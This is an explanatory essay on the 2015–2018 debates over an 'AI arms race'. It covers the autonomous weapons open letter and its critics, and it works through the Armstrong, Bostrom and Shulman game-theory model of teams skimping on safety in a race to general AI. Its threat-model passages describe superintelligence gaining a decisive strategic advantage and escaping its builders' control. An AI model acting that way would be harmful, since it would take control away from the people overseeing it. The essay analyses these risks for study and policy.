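# The autonomous weapons arms race and the race to general AI in public debate, 2015 to 2018

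## Two competitions that were both called an AI race

Between 2015 and 2018, researchers, politicians and journalists often warned of an "AI arms race", but they used the phrase for two different competitions. In one, militaries compete to field weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In the other, companies or states compete to be first to build a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and they neglect safety on the way. The competitors are mostly different, and so are the prizes and the dangers. Neither a treaty against autonomous weapons nor an agreement among AI companies to slow down would limit the other competition.

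### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives a much-used example, an armed quadcopter (a small helicopter with four rotors) that searches for and kills people who fit a given description. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group worried about large-scale technological risks, published the letter with the signatures of many AI researchers. The definition excludes drones whose remote pilots decide when to fire and cruise missiles whose targets people have picked.

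The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), separates three grades of machine. An automatic machine, such as an explosive on a tripwire, reacts mechanically to one thing. An automated system runs through several pre-programmed steps. An autonomous system has some latitude in how it reaches a goal, within limits that its programmers set. Some real weapons are hard to classify this way. For example, some warships have long carried defences that can shoot at an incoming missile before a sailor could give the order. Whether those count as autonomous depends on the definition, and governments have never agreed on one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2014) noted this after a meeting with officials from 21 states, and the UN's disarmament office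 repeated it nine years later in its *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023).

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the CCW as a 1981 UN convention for prohibiting or restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. One of its protocols bans lasers designed to blind. By 2016 the convention had 123 member states, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants autonomous weapons banned. The main military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, are all members. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

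The CCW had taken up autonomous weapons well before the public argument of 2015. Its members agreed on 15 November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on the subject, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013). The meeting lasted four days in May 2014, and UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) called it the "very first step" by states to examine what such weapons would mean. Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), written for the campaign, recorded a second meeting on 13 to 17 April 2015. The researchers' letter came three months later. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher and one of its organisers, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it should "help move the UN talks along". The signers were joining a diplomatic process that already had a mandate but had no draft treaty.

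### General AI and superintelligence

Nearly all the AI of those years was narrow. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, could only play Go. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An employer could use the same system for accounting and patent law.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, including physics and military strategy. AlphaGo does not qualify because it surpasses people only at Go. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. They also explain why it might arrive soon after general AI. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a system that could do it well might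 help to build a better system, which could then build a better one still. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion, though not everyone believes it would happen.

The best-known evidence in 2015 of how far off general AI might be was a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for this because they feared that established names would put some respondents off. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of such a machine by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow was 10 percent within two years of such a machine existing and 75 percent within 30 years.

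The sample leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences in Oxford on general AI and its risks. Among the hundred most cited researchers in the field, 29 answered. Their median date for even odds was 2050, ten years later than the conference-goers', and on average they put the probability of existential catastrophe at 8 percent, compared with the conference-goers' 24 percent. The two groups therefore agreed more closely on timing, which both placed around the middle of the century, than on risk. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect general AI within a decade, and that a few maintain it is already here. Part of the disagreement is over what "general AI" means. Rendall and colleagues define it as matching the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, which is much harder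 than matching a typical worker.

### Three terms from the study of conflict

In security studies, "arms race" strictly means that rivals raise their military spending or expand their forces abnormally fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with their navies before the First World War. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) takes its definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who added that the growth must come from the military competition itself and not from domestic causes. By this standard, a country that merely replaces old equipment with new is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Most people who said "AI arms race" between 2015 and 2018 used the term more loosely, and scholars later compared it with actual spending.

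A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022). In the First World War, for example, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much. With AI, the worry is speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked what his country would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that made them faster, "even if they're bad". A military that kept humans in charge might feel forced to hand over decisions too.

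Making a rival less secure is sometimes sensible. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who points out that it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds with similar measures and both states end up no more secure than before, or less secure. This can happen without an abnormal rise in budgets, so states can be in a security dilemma over AI without being in an arms race in the strict sense.

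A decisive strategic advantage, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. There is no clear historical example. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online discussion of the book hosted by Katja Grace (2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquerors Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had contributed much to these victories. The same reader also proposed the United States in the first years of the atomic bomb, when no other country had one. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have survived losing some cities too.

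Leading technical projects have usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom argued that if an AI system's abilities grew explosively, a lead of that size could let the first project reach superintelligence while the runner-up was still far behind. The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted this in a contribution to Grace's page. He argued that new technologies normally spread because the inventor earns more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group that keeps its invention to itself does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Christiano's view implies that whoever comes second in the race to general AI loses money and prestige, much as in other industries.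 A state that comes second may lose its independence if Bostrom is right, which makes the pressure to cut corners far greater.

### Where the harm comes from

In the weapons race, the harm comes from weapons that spread and work as intended, such as a quadcopter that kills the people its owner told it to kill. According to the 2015 letter, autonomous weapons would need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market, terrorists and dictators.

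In the AGI race, the harm comes mainly from a system its own builder cannot control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already put this idea into a formal model, in which teams skimp on precautions to finish first and there are no weapons. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the example of an AI that needs six months of extra work to make it safe after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals are a few weeks behind would lose the lead to someone less careful if it stopped to do the same.

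| | Weapons race | AGI race |
|---|---|---|
| Who competes | Militaries | Companies and research teams, possibly states |
| For what | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | The first general AI, with superintelligence perhaps soon after |
| What the winner gains | Faster and cheaper forces, until rivals copy them | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage, if the system obeys its builder |
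| How the harm comes about | The weapons work, get cheap and spread to more users | The builder skimps on safety and loses control of the system |
| When people in 2015 expected it | "Years, not decades" (the 2015 letter) | Even odds around 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom) |

The dangers of the two races overlap. Militaries in a hurry also cut precautions, with or without AI. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. A rush to field AI weapons could become what researchers call a race to the bottom on safety. Similarly, a general AI that obeyed its builder perfectly could still do great harm if the builder were a tyrant. Bostrom distinguishes the "control problem", getting the system to do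 what its designers intend, from the "political problem", getting those who command it to use it for the common good.

Bostrom also treats the two races separately. He lists autonomous weapons among the short- and medium-term concerns, along with cyberattacks and surveillance, and acknowledges that such weapons might reduce civilian deaths. He discusses the race to superintelligence in the long-term half of the paper, where the stakes include human survival. Few newspaper readers would have seen the distinction drawn this way.

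### The race for national leadership in AI

In 2017 a third meaning became prominent, that of a competition between states for the economic and technological lead in AI as a whole. It made the first two meanings easier to confuse. China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. More than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives by April 2019, according to CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019).

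The prize in this race is a broad economic and military advantage, not a weapon or a general AI. Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed both armies and factories. He deals only with narrow AI because experts could not agree whether machines cleverer than people were decades or centuries away. A country could lead by having better image recognition, more trained engineers and more productive hospitals. The Washington think tank CNAS took a similar view in *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which reports that Robert Work and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, had likened the contest to the race to the Moon. The paper expects the AI race to be more intense because many more countries and companies could take part.

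"Leader in AI" can mean the country with the strongest AI industry, the best autonomous weapons, or the laboratory closest to general AI. A single paragraph of the CNAS report discusses effective military forces, leadership of the world economy, and then a race to the bottom on safety, the danger described in the AGI model. A reader who knew about only one of the three races could easily think the whole paragraph was about that one.

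In American politics, the national race and the race to general AI have since merged. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI before China. They add that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### The episodes in order

- **October 2013:** Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish their model of a race to build the first AI.
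- **28 July 2015:** AI and robotics researchers present their open letter on autonomous weapons.
- **December 2015:** Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announce OpenAI.
- **January 2017:** A conference at Asilomar in California produces a list of AI principles, two of them about races.
- **April 2017:** The US Department of Defense sets up Project Maven, which applies AI to drone video.
- **September 2017:** Putin speaks about leadership in AI, and Musk responds.
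- **November 2017:** A formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons meets for the first time under the CCW.
- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- **June 2018:** Google decides not to renew its Project Maven contract.
- **July 2018:** Companies and researchers pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons.
- **2018 to 2021:** Security scholars test whether "AI arms race" is the right name.

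## The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the open letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the main meetings in the field. The letter was 437 words long, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, and ended with a single demand, for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

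### Organisers and signers

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, came to the subject in February 2013, when he received an email from Human Rights Watch that he recalled as puzzling (Russell, 2022). The organization wanted support for a new campaign against killer robots and worried that such machines might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. Russell already knew arms control, having spent more than a decade on ways to verify the nuclear test ban treaty. Walsh was a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. The physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which hosted the letter and verified the signatures.

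The number of signers grew fastest in the first days. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned for a ban, reported about 1,500 on release and more than 17,000 a week later in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. On 29 July, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people. An undated later list from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) has 2,981 researchers among 20,171 names. Researchers, who gave the letter its authority, made up about one in seven signers in both counts. By October 2016, more than 3,000 researchers had signed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter gives a total of 34,378 signatures.

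The AI and robotics researchers, who made up a seventh of the signers, included prominent figures. Tegmark noted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed, as did the deep learning pioneers Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The other signers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

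### How one country's weapons become everyone's

The argument has five steps:

1. AI has reached a point where militaries could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades".
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons are cheap to mass-produce, so they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. Once they are on the black market, buyers will use them for assassinations, repression and ethnic killing.
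5. A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control should prevent the race.

The signers mentioned only in passing that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives and might make leaders more willing to go to war. They focused on what would happen after the weapons spread.

In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), the French AI researchers Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Catherine Tessier and the American philosopher Thomas Powers went through the letter line by line and rejected much of it. They doubted that the weapons were close. Existing weapons could recognise large objects such as tanks and radars by matching sensor signals against a database, but they could not tell whether civilians were nearby. People are harder to classify than tanks, and if humans cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in a set of photographs, a machine that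 learns from the same photographs will not be able to either.

A good objection to the idea of a robot that obeys the laws of war is that one that ignores them is much easier to build. Paulo Santos, a scientist who signed the letter, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* that any intelligent-robotics laboratory could, within weeks, make a machine that tracks and fires on anything that moves, though it couldn't climb stairs. The signers had claimed only that deployment was feasible "practically if not legally", and a warlord would not wait for robots that can recognise civilians before using them.

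Later evidence mostly supports the letter on timing. In 2022, Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that such weapons existed and that some armies were already using them. Their use in war is harder to establish. The UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any when they renewed their call for restrictions in August 2026, according to PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

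The signers offered no evidence for their claim that one country's programme would set off a race. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) supplied some reasoning: if the United States began to fight with swarms of cheap unmanned machines, or merely gained the ability to, its competitors would want them too, and they already did. Even Ganascia and colleagues thought this step probable. But states do not copy every weapon. The Cipher Brief's 2017 commentary *Killer Robots Drive Concern* lists several that militaries have held back from without a formal treaty, including neutron bombs, anti-satellite weapons and saw-edged bayonets. A race was likely, because a faster fighting force is harder to forgo than a crueller bayonet, but "virtually inevitable" is too strong.

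Ganascia and colleagues found a contradiction between the letter's predictions of an arms race and of autonomous weapons spreading widely. Nuclear weapons started an arms race, they argued, yet few states acquired them because they were so hard to make. If only major powers can afford to develop autonomous weapons, poor countries and terrorists will not have them soon. If anyone can make them cheaply, it is unclear why the outcome should depend on a major power developing them first.

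The two claims can both be true if development is expensive and copying is cheap, as is often the case with software. The critics partly concede this, accepting that major powers might pioneer weapons that others could then copy, and that cheap weapons would give those powers a strong reason to stay ahead. In that case, the spread of the weapons would prolong the race.

They also asked why autonomous weapons should be "ideal" for ethnic killing. Nothing suggested that these weapons could pick out members of an ethnic group better than existing ones could, and people who wage dirty wars may not care much about precision. The signers could have dropped the word "ideal" without losing much. Human Rights Watch had already pointed out to Russell that robots lack the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers. A dictator who fears that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd could use a machine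 instead, even if its aim were poor.

### Whether a ban could work

The argument is weakest between its last two steps, because the ordinary, cheap parts that make the weapons dangerous also make a ban hard to enforce. Santos signed as a pacifist but expected a ban to push the work into underground laboratories, and preferred rules that would track each development case by case. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* quotes Evan Ackerman, a journalist at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, who suggested that small commercial quadcopters might already be as advanced as military ones, and said that nobody was going to stop improving them because everybody wants delivery drones.

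Walsh conceded much of this in an essay for The Conversation on the day of the launch. He accepted that a ban would not stop the technology, since a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon, and that it would not stop terrorists. But he argued that terrorists would have to build their own weapons, because no company would be selling them. His model was the UN protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998. Eye surgeons use much the same technology every day, yet no arms manufacturer sells a laser for blinding soldiers.

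A ban might keep a terrorist group from buying ten thousand factory-made quadcopters but do little to stop it from rigging up ten in a garage. That is more modest than the benefit claimed in the letter, but it would still be worth having because the worst cases in the letter depend on mass production.

The signers wrote that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and have broadly supported the treaties against them. Most AI researchers, they said, likewise did not want to build AI weapons or see others tarnish the field by doing so. Ganascia and colleagues replied that German and French chemists had developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that the ban came from general horror at the results, not from scientists. Physicists had also staffed the nuclear weapons laboratories in large numbers. This history does not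 contradict the signers' claim that scientists supported the treaties, but it does suggest that researchers' distaste will not stop governments from developing a weapon they want, and that a ban may have to wait until people have seen the victims. Blinding lasers are the better precedent, because states banned them before anyone had used them on a battlefield.

The comparison is also weak on verification. As Santos observed, nuclear weapons and usable biological weapons require specialised laboratories and materials that are easy to track. Inspectors can look for these, but a drone that waits for a human order may need only a software update to attack without one.

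Weapons bans have a mixed record. The Cipher Brief counts the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers among the large successes, and a twelfth-century pope's ban on crossbows and early twentieth-century limits on submarines among the failures. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons despite the treaties. Bans tend to hold less well when a weapon is widely available and armies find it useful, and autonomous weapons seem likely to be both. A ban also requires a clear line between what states may have and what they may not.

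### "Offensive" and "meaningful human control"

The letter drew that line with two phrases and defined neither. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an essay in The Conversation, pointed out at the time that the word "offensive" made the letter's demand narrower than that of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. The reason for the restriction was probably practical, since no navy would have given up its Phalanx guns because of the letter. Monika Chansoria, who argued for regulation in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed systems the restriction would spare: the US Navy's Phalanx, in use since 1980, Germany's Mantis and Israel's Iron Dome, all of which shoot down incoming projectiles with little or no human involvement.

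But "offensive" describes how somebody uses a weapon more than the weapon itself. In The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, Walsh cited the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea, as proof that robots can already kill without human intervention. Walsh wrote that in automatic mode it would shoot anyone up to four kilometres away who did not clearly raise their hands in surrender. A few lines later, Walsh wrote that the organisers had nothing against defensive weapons. A gun that guards a border is defensive on most readings, so the ban might not have covered Walsh's own example of a killer robot.

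Popular Science described a similar problem with drones that attack only other drones. These may dive at enemy drones above a crowd of civilians and explode before any human can stop them, even though they seem as defensive as a Phalanx.

"Meaningful human control" was vague too. A British non-profit had coined the phrase in 2013, and it caught on at the UN talks. The political scientist Heather Roff told Popular Science that everyone liked the sound of it but still had to ask what it meant. Four weeks before the letter came out, the Future of Life Institute had approved a $104,000 grant for Roff and the non-profit to study autonomous weapons and help clarify the phrase. The letter's organisers were therefore funding research into their central term while asking governments to put it into a treaty. This is a normal way for a treaty to begin, but it left governments to work out most of the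 substance.

Santos objected to the phrase on moral grounds. It implied that killing large numbers of people was acceptable as long as a human chose the targets, and humans had chosen Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

The best-known attack on the letter appeared in IEEE Spectrum within days. Ackerman (2015) assumed that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots and asked whether they might perform better in combat than armed humans. In Ackerman's view, the letter's most significant assumption was that robots are more likely than people to cause unintended deaths. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes the reasoning at length. Ackerman argued that rules of engagement depend on facts that sensors can detect, such as whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it. Ackerman also argued that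 a self-driving car that is 5 percent safer than a human driver is worth having even though it sometimes crashes, and suggested that if armed robots could reduce casualties in the same way, we may be obliged to develop them.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a more careful version of the case in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. He argued that soldiers commit war crimes out of revenge, fear, inexperience and sometimes pleasure. A robot has none of these motives, and it can hold its fire when unsure of a target because it does not need to protect itself. Arkin expected the necessary technology to take considerable time. He did not rule out a ban, but he thought it better to ask for a moratorium while research continued.

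Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to Ackerman in the same magazine that their case rested on where an arms race would lead, not on robots being worse than soldiers. Both sides could be right about their own question, because a disciplined army might kill fewer civilians with autonomous weapons while a militia that bought the same weapons might deliberately kill many more. Ackerman's checklist helps only if whoever programs the robot wants to spare civilians. Even then, it suits a soldier with a raised rifle better than a guerrilla war, where, as a contributor to the Bulletin quotes Russell as saying, "'combatant' is not a visual category".

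Asaro's essay is more vulnerable than the letter to Ackerman's and Arkin's arguments, because it starts with the same issue. Asaro doubted that algorithms could distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and better algorithms would weaken that argument. Several of Asaro's other arguments would still hold. Asaro argued that if nobody can predict which targets a weapon will choose, nobody is clearly responsible for the deaths, and that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may start more wars. Hackers could also turn the weapons on their owners, and opposing systems could escalate a conflict without any human decision. Asaro also thought it wrong in itself to let machines decide who lives and who dies. Most of these reasons would apply even if only one country had the weapons and never lost control of them, whereas the letter's argument depends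 on an arms race.

The philosopher Jai Galliott had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but by 30 July he was calling the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). He argued, among other things, that such weapons already existed. Walsh replied that this hardly mattered, since armies had used anti-personnel mines for decades before the Ottawa Treaty banned them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott never described what the world would eventually look like without a ban. That is a fair question, though a bad outcome without a ban does not show that a ban would prevent it.

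### Geist: the race had already begun

In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, the historian Edward Geist (2016) accepted that there was a danger but thought the letter had come too late. He argued that AI research had been tied to defence throughout its history and that an AI arms race was already well under way, so the letter's "key question", whether to start such a race or prevent it, was out of date. Security scholars later examined whether military AI in 2016 met the strict definition of an arms race. Whether a race had already begun matters less to the case for a ban than Geist's title suggests, since the landmine treaty was also agreed after the weapon existed.

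Geist's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not involve selecting or attacking targets. For example, a false alarm from software used to warn a president of incoming nuclear missiles could lead to millions of deaths. Countries could fully comply with a ban on autonomous weapons and still use such software.

Geist wanted AI researchers to manage the race by developing a security culture, monitoring new military applications and building up "Track II" diplomacy, meaning informal contacts between experts who do not speak for their governments. These contacts could help make later arms control agreements possible. This programme is slower than the letter's and would require more of researchers than signing a letter, but the two are compatible.

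### What the letter left out

The letter doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence. The armed quadcopter it uses as an example needs only narrow AI, and the dangers it describes come from the people who own the weapons. LeCun and Bengio could sign it even though both had told Popular Science that talk of an AI apocalypse was largely irrelevant and bad for the field.

The letter's wording was less careful than its argument. Within a few lines the signers moved from a "global AI arms race" to "AI weapon development" and then a "military AI arms race", as though these were the same. Ganascia and colleagues complained that the letter also seemed to use "autonomous weapon", "AI weapon" and "AI arms" interchangeably. These terms differ in meaning, since a human may still choose the target of a missile that uses AI to plan its route, and a simple autopilot is autonomous in a sense without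 any AI. Anyone who read only the sentence calling a "global AI arms race" the key question for humanity could reasonably have thought it covered AI of every kind.

The list of signatories encouraged readers to associate the autonomous weapons letter with general AI. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had also signed the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 open letter on AI safety, which touched on the possibility of machines wiping out humankind. Demis Hassabis, another signatory, was running DeepMind, which hoped to build general AI, and Musk would help found OpenAI, which had the same goal, that December.

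George Dvorsky, who wrote the Gizmodo article, misread the letter even though he had signed it. He predicted that systems of "greater-than-human intelligence" would one day fight each other too fast for people to follow, and called this exactly the kind of arms race the signers wanted to avoid. The letter describes no such scenario, and Dvorsky confused the weapons race with the danger of superhuman AI. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists connected the two more defensibly, arguing that states competing over weapons would feel driven to develop ever-stronger AI, which might then escape its makers' control. Readers can assess whether that causal link holds.

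Campaigners against autonomous weapons later regretted the overlap. Asaro wrote in 2018 that some observers' worry about an AI arms race had overshadowed their worry about the weapons themselves.

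## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of a race to build general AI

The journal *AI & Society* published *Racing to the Precipice* online on 1 August 2015, four days after Russell and Walsh presented the weapons letter. The paper's abstract also describes an "AI arms race", but its model contains no weapons. Armstrong and colleagues had first published the model in October 2013 as a report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

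In the eight-page report, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster was possible and became more likely the more the winning team skimped on safety, and then asked what would make rational teams skimp. They did not argue that AI would be powerful or hard to control. They had AI in mind, but thought the model would suit other technology races in which whoever finishes first gains a large advantage. In the abstract of the journal version, they added that the results could guide safer development if the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

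### The rules of the race

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
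- Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, the gaps in skill are usually much larger than what a team could gain by being careless. If µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions.

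At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### How much safety each team chooses

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

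Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real state of AI research, because organisations know what resources they have and do not know how hard AI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

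- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives **s = µ/(en)**. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses complete safety.

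If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so more capable teams take fewer risks. If µ is below en − e + 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

If everyone's capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. To overtake a leader with safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most that much. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of only 0.2, and its AI has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no larger than e. For a larger µ, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n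 + 1)µⁿ) is added to this.

With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Nobody knows the real value of µ, and the results are very sensitive to it, so they are not forecasts. If µ is 5, two teams at full enmity face a risk of 0 with no information, 5 percent with private information and 19 percent with public information. The important result is whether a change in conditions raises or lowers the risk.

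### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, unless the risk is already zero. Teams cut corners to avoid losing to a rival, and losing matters less to them when enmity is low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, illustrate this with the atomic bomb. The United States took risks because it feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and would presumably have taken fewer if its rival had been Britain. Rendall and colleagues expect similar reasoning in a race to superintelligence, where officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. In the model, the risk can reach double digits without extreme enmity. With two teams, no information and µ = 1, it passes 10 percent at an enmity of about 0.56.

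Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the public-information case to study another option, in which AI companies promise to share any extraordinary profits. Such a promise would make losing less bad, which amounts to lower enmity. With two teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44, partly because disaster is less likely and partly because second place is worth more. The teams therefore have a selfish reason to make the promise before the race, but the winner would also have a selfish reason to break it afterwards, and nothing in the model prevents that.

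Having fewer teams usually reduces the danger as well. In a field of five, a team that knows nothing about capabilities has only a one in five chance of winning, so the danger it adds by cutting corners seldom ends up in the AI that gets built. It therefore has less to lose by cutting corners and just as much to gain. When capabilities are public, adding teams also narrows the average gap between the top two, from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five.

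As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively irresponsible*, also finds that additional players make a race less reckless. The paper starts from 1942, when physicists in both the American and the German nuclear projects worried that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. The advice to merge teams is therefore less secure than the advice to reduce enmity.

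### Why knowing more can hurt

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team has a reason to gamble on safety if it learns that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, and without that information it cannot tell whether it needs to.

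It is less clear whether public information is worse than private. In the table, two teams at an enmity of 0.5 are safer when information is public, because a runner-up that can see it is well behind gives up and the leader has less need to take risks. But if µ rises from 1 to 5, public information becomes the more dangerous case, with a risk of about 10 percent compared with 3 percent for private. When information is private, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all the other teams to be weak too, and this becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When information is public, a winner can be dangerous if the top two teams are close.

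Bostrom described the model's results less carefully in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that more competitors meant more risk in every scenario and that each increase in information made the race worse, but neither claim holds generally in the model.

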